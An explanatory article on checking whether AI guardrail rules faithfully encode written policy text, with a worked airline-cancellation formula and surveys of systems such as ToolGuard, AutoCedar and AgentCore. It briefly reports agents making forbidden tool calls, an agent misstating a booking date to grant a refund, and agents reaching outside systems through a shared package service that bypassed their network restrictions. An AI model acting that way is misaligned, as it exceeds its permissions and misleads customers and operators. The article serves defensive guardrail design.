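# Verifying the Translation of Policy Text into AI Guardrail Rules

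## From written policy to enforced rule: where the guarantee stops

A guardrail is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs and planned actions, and blocks any that break a rule. Organisations use guardrails to hold AI systems to written policies, such as rules on which refunds a customer-service system may grant or which files an assistant may send outside the company. The policy text is the document that states what the system may, must or must not do. A translator converts this text into constraints, which are rules the guardrail can enforce. The translator is increasingly a language model with some software around it. If it gets the policy wrong, the guardrail will enforce the wrong policy, even if it applies every constraint correctly.

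Constraints take several forms, and *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls actually check, includes examples of most of them. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit in which developers program sequences of checks. Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies text. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and checks an agent's actions against them. A constraint can also be a prompt instructing a second model to judge each case. Judging models and classifiers can err on any input, so only logical rules or code could be enforced exactly.

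The stakes are highest with tool-calling agents, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines as language models that can invoke tools from a list by generating a call. For example, an airline's help-desk agent cancels a booking by outputting the name of the cancellation tool and a reservation number. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts checks on such calls as output guardrails, along with checks on the text that users see.

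The easiest way to apply a policy to an agent is to paste it into the prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared the two approaches using an agent built on a 26-billion-parameter open model. With an airline's policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the calls that changed something broke the policy. When enforced rules checked calls before they reached the tools, the share fell to 2.6%. The prompt-only figure depends heavily on how the policy is read, and drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of one clause about customer confirmation. Stronger models also propose forbidden calls. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro behind a guardrail called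 FORGE, which refused 93 calls in 68 of 600 airline conversations.

### Enforcing a rule exactly

Take a rule from the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark by Victor Barres and colleagues in which agents serve simulated customers. A little simplified, it reads:

> The agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours (B), or the airline cancelled the flight (F), or the customer has travel insurance (I) and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling (C).

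The original also lets business-class passengers cancel, and it excludes trips that the passenger has partly flown. Each letter stands for a fact that is either true or false. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the rule becomes

B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C).

The airline's booking software doesn't check any of this. It accepts a cancellation call even when the rule forbids it, so compliance depends on the agent.

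A guardrail does that job instead of the agent. It intercepts the cancellation call before it reaches the booking system. It determines B, F and I from the booking record and C from the reason the customer gave, evaluates the formula, and then allows or refuses the call. The agent may recall the policy incorrectly or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, but its reasoning is not used to compute the verdict. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as untrusted and places both the monitor and the policy in the trusted base, meaning the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

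In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show how strong the guarantee can be. They wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their guardrail allows a call only if at least one permission applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no data it needs is missing or malformed. They defined what each rule means separately from the running program, then proved that the program's verdict agrees with the definition for every possible history of events. In tests with five Qwen models on τ²-Bench tasks, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, while agents behind the guardrail carried out none.

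Some policies cannot be enforced this exactly. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proved which policies a gate can enforce if it must decide before each action. Roughly, every violation must occur at a specific action that the gate can recognise as a violation from the history so far. A gate can't enforce "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation", because when the payment is made, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a related result about free text, that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. The cancellation rule easily meets both conditions, since it needs four yes-or-no facts and one short formula.

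### Three questions that a correct verdict depends on

When an agent behind a guardrail wrongly cancels a booking, or wrongly refuses to, the rule may not match the policy text, the enforcer may not have applied the rule, or the facts given to the rule may be false. Ruling out one of these faults is no evidence about the others.

The Lean proof shows that the enforcer applies the rule to calls that reach it. Someone still has to ensure that every call does, a condition Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation. They acknowledge that agent code could bypass FORGE by writing directly to a network socket. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real failure of this kind, in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. The agents' direct connections were restricted, but a shared package service could make outside requests on their behalf.

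A correct rule also fails when it is given false facts. In a transcript in *The Agent Knew* (2026), an agent tells a customer that a booking made on May 12 falls within 24 hours of May 15, then cancels it and refunds $490. If a guardrail had taken B from the agent's statement, the correct formula would have evaluated to true. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by reading such facts from a snapshot of the company's database. C is harder because it depends on what the customer says, and no booking record can settle it. Palumbo and colleagues describe a simulated customer who booked by accident and tries rewording the reason to get around the restriction.

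Neither proofs nor good data can establish whether the rule matches the policy text. Palumbo and colleagues write that if the formal policy leaves out a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent". Sankar and colleagues list errors in writing out the policy among the things their proofs do not catch. A language model drafted their rules, and people corrected them by hand. Two of the finished rules are knowingly stricter than the benchmark's text, and they account for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the guardrail stopped.

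The results also show that these failures are hard to tell apart from outside. With the guardrail running and returning feedback to the agent, a second language model used as a judge still flagged 88 conversations, 6.5% of the total, as breaking the written policy, although every call in them had satisfied the Lean rules. An audit found requirements missing from the Lean rules, incorrect records of customer consent, and mistakes by the judge, which had flagged 18 roaming activations even though the phone lines were abroad. A count of apparent violations would not have separated these causes.

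Interception and fact-gathering are engineering problems with a long history in computer security. Matching a rule to a policy text is a more unusual problem because the text is not a mathematical object.

### Two faulty translations

Suppose the translator produces (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C. The letters and connectives are all there, but the bracket has moved, so every cancellation now requires a covered reason. A customer who booked an hour ago and changed their mind can't cancel. Or suppose the translator drops the last condition and produces B ∨ F ∨ I. Then anyone with insurance can cancel for any reason.

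Each of the four facts can be true or false, so there are 16 possible cases. C has a value even for uninsured customers, because it records only whether the insurance covers that kind of reason. Grouping the cases that behave alike leaves five rows.

| Situation | Cases | B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C) | (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C | B ∨ F ∨ I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or F true, C true | 6 | allow | allow | allow |
| B or F true, C false | 6 | allow | **block** | allow |
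| B and F false, I true, C true | 1 | allow | allow | allow |
| B and F false, I true, C false | 1 | block | block | **allow** |
| B, F and I false | 2 | block | block | block |

The sixes arise because "B or F" can hold in three ways (B alone, F alone, or both), and the customer may or may not have insurance in each. The correct rule allows 13 cases. The version with the moved bracket allows 7 of those 13 and nothing else, so it makes 6 wrong blocks, which are cases the policy permits but the rule forbids. The version without C allows all 13 and one that the policy forbids, which is a wrong allow. In Ray's theory, a gate is sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never interferes with compliant behaviour. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound.

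These counts don't measure how often each error would occur, so six against one does not make the moved bracket six times worse. The single wrong allow applies to the insured customer whose plans have changed, who may well be one of the most common callers. Wrongful refusals are also more likely to come to light, because a customer who is wrongly refused is likely to complain, while one who gets an undeserved refund has little reason to. The moved bracket is a realistic mistake, since Palumbo and colleagues found essentially the same fault in rules that a language model had produced from the airline policy.

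### Why a program cannot simply compare the rule with the text

The table could be filled in because formulas have a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every expression in the language means. Once the four facts are fixed, each formula yields one verdict. Lean has such a definition, and so does Datalog, the database language in which Palumbo and colleagues write their rules, but English does not. For example, an earlier version of the benchmark, *τ-bench* (2024) by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, let economy passengers cancel only if "travel insurance is bought and the condition is met", leaving the reader to work out what the condition was. The later version states that the insurance must cover the reason for cancelling.

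When both rules have a formal semantics, they can be compared with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true together. To test a candidate against the correct rule, the solver first searches for a case in which the correct rule is true and the candidate is false. Any such case is a wrong block. For the moved bracket, the solver might return a booking made today (B true) and a reason outside the insurance (C false). It then searches for a case in which the candidate is true and the correct rule is false, which would be a wrong allow. If neither kind of case exists, the two rules are equivalent.

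With sixteen cases, a table can do the same job. Real policies contain amounts and dates, which no table could cover completely. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers can handle these because they work with arithmetic as well as logic. Given "at most 24 hours" and "less than 24 hours", such a solver would report that the rules differ at exactly 24 hours.

But the solver needs two formulas to compare, and the airline has only one formula and a paragraph of English. Someone must first translate that paragraph correctly into B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C). Anyone with a reliable way to do that could use the resulting formula as the rule and skip the comparison.

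### When a language model writes the rule

People mistranslated policies into code long before language models existed. Writing formal constraints by hand is laborious and, as *MENTOR* (2026) notes in presenting its own guardrail, difficult even for experts. That is much of the reason people hand the work to a model. But according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, existing approaches typically leave the translation to a model call that nobody validates.

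Yu and colleagues' compiler had to repair or reject 36.7% of the 79 candidate rules that a model extracted from the airline policy, and 13.2% of the 53 from a retail policy, because the rules could not work as written. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get started. A person would understand what the clause meant, but an enforcer applies the rule as written.

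Defects like that are easier to find. Yu and colleagues found them mechanically, by comparing each rule with the descriptions of the tools, without a solver or a second model. Such a check would miss the moved bracket, because that formula refers only to facts that exist. The formula also runs without error and gives the right answer in ten of sixteen cases.

Enforcement also makes a misreading consistent. An agent with the policy in its prompt interprets the text afresh in each conversation, so it may get it wrong in some and right in others. A translator interprets the text once, and the guardrail applies that interpretation until somebody changes the rule. An airline that installed (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C would turn away every customer who called an hour after booking to say they had picked the wrong date, and it could still prove that its software had followed the rule.

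## How language models generate constraints from policy text

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole policy text and ask for finished rules. Most systems divide the work into stages. They split the text into atomic requirements, which each demand one thing, and fix a vocabulary of actions and attributes that rules may mention. Then they write a rule for each requirement, bind its terms to tool arguments and data fields, and install the result in the guardrail. Some systems merge or reorder these stages.

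An error at any stage can survive into the installed rule. The table lists the main kinds, with examples from the airline's cancellation policy.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The policy requires the customer to confirm the cancellation, but no rule does | Wrong allow |
| Invention | A rule demands 48 hours' notice, which the policy never mentions | Wrong block |
| Lost exception | The rule leaves out the exclusion of partly flown trips | Wrong allow |
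| Wrong AND/OR grouping | Every cancellation needs a covered reason: (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C | Wrong block |
| Wrong scope | The conditions for cancelling also apply to adding a bag | Wrong block |
| Term bound to the wrong field | The 24 hours count from the departure time, not the time of booking | Both |

The effects belong to these examples. Losing an exception to a prohibition, for instance, would cause wrong blocks.

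### Splitting the text into requirements

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that turns a policy into Python functions that run before tool calls. For each of the agent's tools in turn, a model lists the policy statements that apply, searches again for any it missed, splits statements joined by "or", and merges duplicates. It archives statements that no guardrail could check before the call, with an explanation for a human expert. The developers link each statement to its source passages to limit fabrication by the model.

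Omissions were the larger problem. The team mapped passages of the τ-bench airline policy to the benchmark's 14 tools by hand, then compared the models' mappings with their own. On average, GPT-4o found 77% of the passages in the human mapping, and 88% of the passages it listed were in that mapping. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 57%. When the team added irrelevant rules to the policy, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the two measures, fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. Newer models may do better than these two, which date from 2024, but company policies are usually longer than the benchmark's. The team worries more about omissions than about surplus passages because an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one.

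The size of the pieces of policy text given to the model also affects the rules it writes. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) compares three sizes in Policy→Tests, a system that extracts structured rules from laws and standards. Single sentences gave incomplete rules when a qualifier was in a neighbouring sentence. Overlapping groups of sentences kept the qualifiers but led the model to write the same rule several times. The researchers settled on paragraphs.

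### Choosing a vocabulary

A rule can make only the distinctions that its vocabulary can express. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that writes rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for specifying who may do what. In one of the paper's examples, a musician shares an album through an app, and the policy text lets band members download any track. If the vocabulary only gives each user a role, such as "band member", a member of any band can download the album. In the researchers' run, the model avoided this by linking each track to an album, each album to a band, and each band to a set of members.

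Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none could have caught the cruder version. AutoCedar therefore has a reviewer, either a person or another model, approve each vocabulary item before the model writes any rules.

### Writing, binding and installing the rules

English often leaves unclear how conditions are grouped. The album policy adds that "The producer may also download any track". This could give the producer a separate right to download or limit downloads to band members who are also the producer. The word "also" suggests the separate right. AutoCedar makes the model record its reading as a set of alternatives (any one of which is enough) plus restrictions that apply to all of them. A ban on downloading embargoed tracks then covers the producer as well as the band. If the text doesn't make clear whether its list of permissions is complete, the system prompts the reviewer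 for an answer.

Binding depends on what data the guardrail can access. ToolGuard's functions receive the arguments of the proposed call and the conversation so far, and they can call read-only tools. A function can check a limit of five passengers from the arguments alone, but it needs the conversation to check the customer's consent and a lookup to check the number of free seats. When a term has several plausible sources, the model can pick the wrong one and still produce code that runs.

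Rules that look reasonable on their own can also conflict when combined. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and one matching prohibition overrides every permission. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund for gold customers.

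### Constraints as code

Before ToolGuard generates code, a model writes examples of requests that comply with each policy statement and requests that violate it. The system turns the examples into tests, then has a model write a function and revise it until the tests pass or the attempts run out. The tests and the code are based on the same interpretation of the policy, so if that interpretation is wrong, a function can pass every test and still enforce the wrong rule.

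Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 tests by hand, covering the six airline tools that change data. Functions that GPT-4.1 wrote from the human mapping passed 82% of the tests on average, compared with 75% for functions it wrote from GPT-4o's mapping. The functions failed more often on requests they should have let through than on requests they should have blocked. The researchers traced this to invented code that stopped a function from running to the end.

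They then ran the whole system on the 22 of the 50 benchmark tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Guardrails raised the agent's success rate on single attempts from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. But the agent can pass most of these tasks by refusing, so they would reveal few of the wrongly blocked actions that the hand-written tests had exposed.

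### Constraints in an authorisation language

Cedar has no loops and has a formal semantics, so a solver can compare two Cedar policies over every possible request. How much the result proves about the translation depends on which policy the candidate is compared with.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write Cedar policies and sent each candidate to two critics. The hard critic is ordinary software that checks the syntax, compares the names in the rules with the declared vocabulary, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It doesn't use the policy text, so the only check on meaning comes from the soft critic, a smaller Gemini model that assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the source documents. Both critics return the problems they find to the generator.

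Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records. Another team had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark with GPT-5.2's help and had coded guardrails for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through their Cedar rules, some of which came from the other team's software rather than the policy. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of 300 runs in which the hand-coded guardrails had left no violations of the 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage of the policy.

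Their figures also fit a guardrail that blocks almost everything. Across all six test conditions, Cedar blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, including 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks with no adversarial prompt. A guardrail that refused every write would have scored higher on this measure. Two of the most often triggered rules require the agent to restate who the patient is and obtain confirmation before writing, but the agent's actions were already recorded, so it couldn't do either in response to a refusal. The blocks may well have been correct under the policy, but the experiment had no independent record of which calls the policy permitted.

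AutoCedar gives the solver something closer to the text to compare with. For each requirement, a model writes one small Cedar condition, and the reviewer sees it in plain English beside its source sentence. Ordinary software then combines the approved conditions into floors, which are sets of requests that the final policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If L is everything in the floors for an action, U is everything within its ceilings, and P is what the candidate policy allows, the solver checks that

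L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

When the text lists every permission, L and U are the same and the policy must match the approved conditions exactly. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the album policy, the solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passes such cases back to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

When the researchers supplied the target, AutoCedar met it in all 221 benchmark tasks, with either GPT-5.5 or the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, at a mean cost below five cents per task. Deriving the target from policy text is now harder than fitting Cedar code to it. Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases with reference policies and gave GPT-6-Luna the text and vocabulary for each. The model's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases when it worked through AutoCedar, and in 132 when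 it wrote the policy directly.

Three AutoCedar runs never finished. In the other 19 failures, the policy satisfied its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the floor contained requests that the reference policy denies, so any policy that passed the check had to wrongly allow some requests. A model wrote the requirement texts from structured specifications, which makes them more explicit than most real documents.

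The researchers also derived 316 test requests from three existing sets of requirements, for course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253, but the policies decided only 109 of them correctly. Most of the failures came from the health-records system, where direct generation defined resources and actions too broadly to preserve distinctions the requirements depended on. The researchers have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers.

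### Structured rules

Policy→Tests turns each rule in a policy into a record, not executable code. The record has fixed fields for the people and data the rule applies to, the hazard, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. Other software can turn the record into a guardrail or a test. One model extracts the rules, a second flags gaps and contradictions, and a third makes small repairs. An optional solver check looks for rules that require and forbid the same thing.

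Datla and colleagues ran the method on parts of the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US health-privacy rule HIPAA and Microsoft's responsible-AI standard. The runs cost about $20 in total. The method produced at least one rule for 55% of the passages that human annotators had marked in the AI Act, and for between 71% and 76% of those in each of the other documents.

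The contents of the rules matched the human versions less well. The average similarity across fields was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison of settings, GPT-5-mini with the flagging and repair steps found 94% of the passages, but its field similarity was only 0.39. A translator can find nearly every relevant passage and still get much of each rule wrong. Some of the gap may reflect ambiguity in the policy text, since the annotators also agreed less about whom a rule applied to (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether a passage contained a rule (0.83).

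Language models repeatedly soften or drop qualifiers, mishandle nested exceptions, and get a rule's scope wrong when the words that determine it appear elsewhere in the document. Putting rules into fixed fields also tends to blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". In a small trial, the team turned three HIPAA rules into guardrails for an assistant, and the share of 60 prompts that led to violations fell from 34% to 5%. A language model counted the violations using descriptions of those same rules, so a misreading of HIPAA would have gone unnoticed.

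### Prompts and trained classifiers

A constraint can stay in ordinary language if another model will apply it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) uses a model to extract rules from a company's design documents and sort them into permitted inputs, forbidden inputs, permitted outputs and forbidden outputs. A second model checks the sorting. The system then adds examples from the documents and turns the result into a prompt for a judging model. Security engineers review the prompt before it is used.

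OpenAI's o1, the best of the four models with reported results, extracted only 53.3% of the requirements that engineers had identified for a human-resources application and 19.4% of those for a security-operations application. GPT-4o then used the prompts to judge 100 test inputs and 100 test outputs per application, and classified between 68% and 73% correctly. The errors may come from prompts that misstate the policy or from the judge misapplying correct prompts, and the accuracy figure combines both.

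A trained classifier contains no readable rule. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a written constitution, which lists allowed and disallowed kinds of content. A language model writes large numbers of synthetic examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them. In the 2026 version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a classifier judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. With this method, an omission is a gap in the generated examples, and the trained network's weights determine how an ambiguous clause is applied. Developers can inspect the constitution and the examples, but they have to judge the finished constraint mainly by its behavior on test cases.

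### Policy authoring in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents. Its policy service lets customers describe rules in ordinary language and converts them to Cedar. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the rules. The service became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers can also use Dogwood, whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026).

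The service builds the vocabulary from the descriptions of the agent's tools. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that each tool becomes an action and each of its parameters becomes a typed field. Cedar rules can test the caller's identity and those parameters, but that may not be enough. The airline's cancellation call takes only a reservation number, so a Cedar rule could not check whether the customer had insurance. A Dogwood rule could check this if an earlier lookup in the same session had returned that information.

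After a model writes a candidate rule, the service checks it against the vocabulary. A solver then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one AWS example, the author meant to allow refunds for gold-tier or platinum-tier customers, but the rule requires a customer to be in both tiers. The solver finds that the rule can never permit a refund. AWS says this process "significantly improves the accuracy" of generated policies, but gives no figures.

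The solver catches that grouping error only because the error makes the rule impossible to satisfy. It would miss the moved bracket in the airline rule, since (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C allows some cancellations and blocks others. It would also miss B ∨ F ∨ I, which omits the condition on covered reasons. Vatsa and colleagues likewise say that AgentCore's checks test generic properties, without a reviewed target for each requirement.

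Checks for consistency and valid fields can also miss a wrong boundary. An April 2026 copy of AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* presents a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", followed by a Cedar rule that permits amounts below 500. The rule would pass both checks, but it wrongly blocks a refund of exactly $500.

Dogwood introduces more ways to bind a term to the wrong thing. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes a request event, a response event for a call that succeeded, and an error event for a call that the gateway denied or the tool failed to complete. The translator has to choose among these events, because a word like "transfer" in the policy text doesn't specify one. Suppose a policy forbids a second transfer within a minute of the last. The rule has to check for an earlier response. If it checks for a request instead, the current transfer matches its own request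 and the rule blocks every transfer.

A rule's scope can also change in translation. Dogwood counts events within one session, so a limit of three transfers per customer becomes a limit of three per session. AWS warns that callers who control their own session identifier can reset the count by starting a new session.

According to AWS's *PolicyGenerationAsset*, each candidate rule comes with the findings of the analysis, and the customer chooses which candidates to turn into policies. By default, the service does not create a policy that has findings against it, but customers can change a setting to ignore them. Customers can also have the gateway log its decisions without enforcing them, which AWS recommends for testing a policy before production. A day of logs would probably expose a rule that blocks every transfer, but it could miss an error that affects only refunds of exactly $500, since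 such a refund might not come up for weeks.

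## What a correct translation would be

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the criterion for a correct translation, meaning that the policy text and the formal rule must give the same authorisation decision in every state the deployed system can reach. A state includes everything the decision could depend on, such as the booking record, the conversation so far and the agent's earlier actions. For the cancellation rule, four yes-or-no facts summarise the state, so the text and the rule must agree in at most sixteen cases.

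Some of the sixteen cases may never occur. Suppose every cancellation by the airline is a covered reason under the insurance. Then F is never true while C is false, and the rule with the moved bracket, (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C, wrongly blocks two cases instead of six. The same formula would be a worse translation at an airline that has the same policy text but whose insurance doesn't cover all of its cancellations.

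Mutual entailment applies to the installed rules as a whole. Two narrower properties help to locate a fault. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the policy text appears in some constraint, and faithfulness means that each constraint has exactly the same meaning as its source requirement. A set of rules can have both and still fail as a whole. For instance, if the policy's author meant a specific permission to override a general ban, faithful Cedar rules for the permission and the ban would together block what the policy permits.

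Nobody can check mutual entailment directly, because English has no formal semantics and is ambiguous at every level. A language model, like any other automated procedure for the task, can only judge probabilistically whether a paragraph and a formula agree. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore looks for weaker versions of the criterion and identifies three open problems.

The first is grounding. A text and a rule can agree or disagree only relative to a fixed set of terms and interpretations, which policies rarely supply. For example, "Do not share sensitive data" does not define "sensitive." In the cancellation rule, C depends on a list of covered reasons that the policy text may not contain.

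Even when every term has a fixed meaning, a translation is still hard to check because comparing English with a formula requires judgement. Restricting the forms that the text and the rule may take could make the comparison more reliable, but it is unknown whether it could become reliable enough to support a meaningful guarantee.

The last problem is synthesizing rules from the policy text. A translator should come with a bound on how far its rules can diverge from the text, and it should be able to refine them as the text changes. Accuracy figures such as AutoCedar's don't provide this bound, because an average over one set of test cases doesn't limit the errors a translator can make on the next policy.

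### Sufficient and necessary rules

A rule can be useful without meeting the full criterion. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) divides the criterion into two halves and matches each to a use. A rule that a system enforces must be sufficient for the policy's intent, meaning that it allows only what the intent allows. A rule that somebody relies on as an assumption about how others behave must be necessary, meaning that it claims no more than the intent guarantees.

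P is the correct cancellation rule, B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C), and R is a candidate rule. R is sufficient if P is true whenever R is (R ⇒ P), in which case R never wrongly allows a cancellation. R is necessary if R is true whenever P is (P ⇒ R), in which case R never wrongly blocks one. Mutual entailment requires R to be both sufficient and necessary.

| Rule | Cases allowed | Wrong allows (of 3 forbidden cases) | Wrong blocks (of 13 permitted cases) | Sufficient | Necessary |
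|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C) | 13 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C | 7 | 0 | 6 | yes | no |
| B ∨ F | 12 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| B ∨ F ∨ I | 14 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Allow everything | 16 | 3 | 0 | no | yes |
| Deny everything | 0 | 0 | 13 | yes | no |

The moved bracket is therefore safe to enforce, despite its wrong blocks. The rule without C is unsafe to enforce but safe to rely on. If the airline's finance team knows that agents follow the policy, it can infer from the rule without C that every cancellation involves a recent booking, a flight the airline cancelled or an insured customer. From the moved bracket, it would infer that every cancellation had a covered reason, which is false in six of the thirteen permitted cases. Some mistranslations are unsafe for both purposes. For example, counting the 24 hours from departure can cause both wrong allows and wrong blocks.

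The rule "deny everything" is sufficient, just as a gate that blocks everything is sound in Ray's theory. Acar and Goldweber treat it as a sign of failure. They write that a search that finds no other sufficient rule should report that it found none instead of outputting the formula "False". A claim that a guardrail is sufficient therefore means little without a separate measure of wrong blocks. The simplest measure is the share of permitted cases that the rule blocks, which is 6 of 13 for the moved bracket and 13 of 13 for "deny everything". A better measure would weight each case by how often it occurs.

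Refusal is also not always safe. If the policy requires the agent to cancel a booking on request when the airline has cancelled the flight, a guardrail that blocks the call makes the agent break the policy. Sufficiency protects against forbidden actions but does not ensure that the agent takes required ones.

Sufficient rules do have a convenient property, which is that joining two of them with "or" gives another sufficient rule. The moved bracket and B ∨ F are both too strict, but

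((B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C) ∨ (B ∨ F) = B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C),

which is exactly the correct rule. Acar and Goldweber use this property in entailment graphs, which search a pool of candidates for sufficient rules. Somebody or something must still judge from the English that each candidate is sufficient. Wrongly rejecting one can only add wrong blocks, whereas wrongly accepting one can let a violation through.

### Whether the text has one right answer

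The table takes P as given, but more than one formula may be a defensible reading of the airline's policy text.

Translation is difficult partly because policy text can leave out context. Acar and Goldweber give the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." If the service must meet the card industry's security standard, the right rule in their example requires certificates from both sides of the connection and a signed token that authorises payments. If the service instead needs two independent layers of authentication, the rule can require certificates plus either a token or a list of approved network addresses. It is unclear whether another second layer would also be acceptable.

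Other uncertainty remains no matter how much context is available. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gives the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart argues that rule-makers can't avoid such gaps, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

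The cancellation formula also has open texture, in C. If the insurance covers illness, it is unclear whether it covers a customer whose dog is ill. The logic is exact once C has a value, but somebody has to supply it. A translator could remove the doubt by replacing C with a closed list of reasons, but it would then be making policy. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that lawmakers sometimes leave words open deliberately, to secure agreement or to allow for changing circumstances.

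The wording of a policy can also differ from what its author meant. Lawyers call a reading textualist if it keeps close to the words, and purposivist if it follows the rule's aim. People who turned legislation into code long treated the work as largely literal translation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift towards other interpretive strategies. For an airline, the choice between a textualist and a purposivist reading could decide the case of a customer who cancels and rebooks every day to keep the 24-hour window open, which the words permit but the author almost certainly did not intend.

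He and colleagues measured how much such choices matter when models judge compliance. They gave five open models 56 broad principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and asked whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the five most disputed principles, the researchers then told every model to use the same interpretive strategy, such as a narrow or a broad reading. This usually reduced disagreement, though the best strategy varied with the principle.

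Principles such as "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" are much vaguer than a refund rule, so the figures probably overstate the problem for company policies. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that an interpretation is correct, because five models told to read a rule narrowly may all produce the same interpretation, one that the rule's author would reject.

Even a text about a precise subject can have more than one reading. An electoral law describes a calculation that turns votes into seats, yet *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) concludes that the text of Italy's law does not determine which function to compute. When competing readings are applied to the 2022 votes, they produce different lists of elected deputies, and one reading reproduces the official outcome, as *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes.

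### How differently careful people encode the same text

Policy texts may not have one obvious formal equivalent, since trained people working separately can encode the same text very differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites an Australian experiment in which three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of the country's Copyright Act in a logic for legal rules. In the first week they worked without contact, and pairs of coders shared on average 4% of their terms and none of their rules. Before the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms, then separately encoded other sections of the Act. The overlap in terms rose to 58%, but the overlap in rules rose only to 1%. Tidying up names and formatting brought the overlap in rules to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second.

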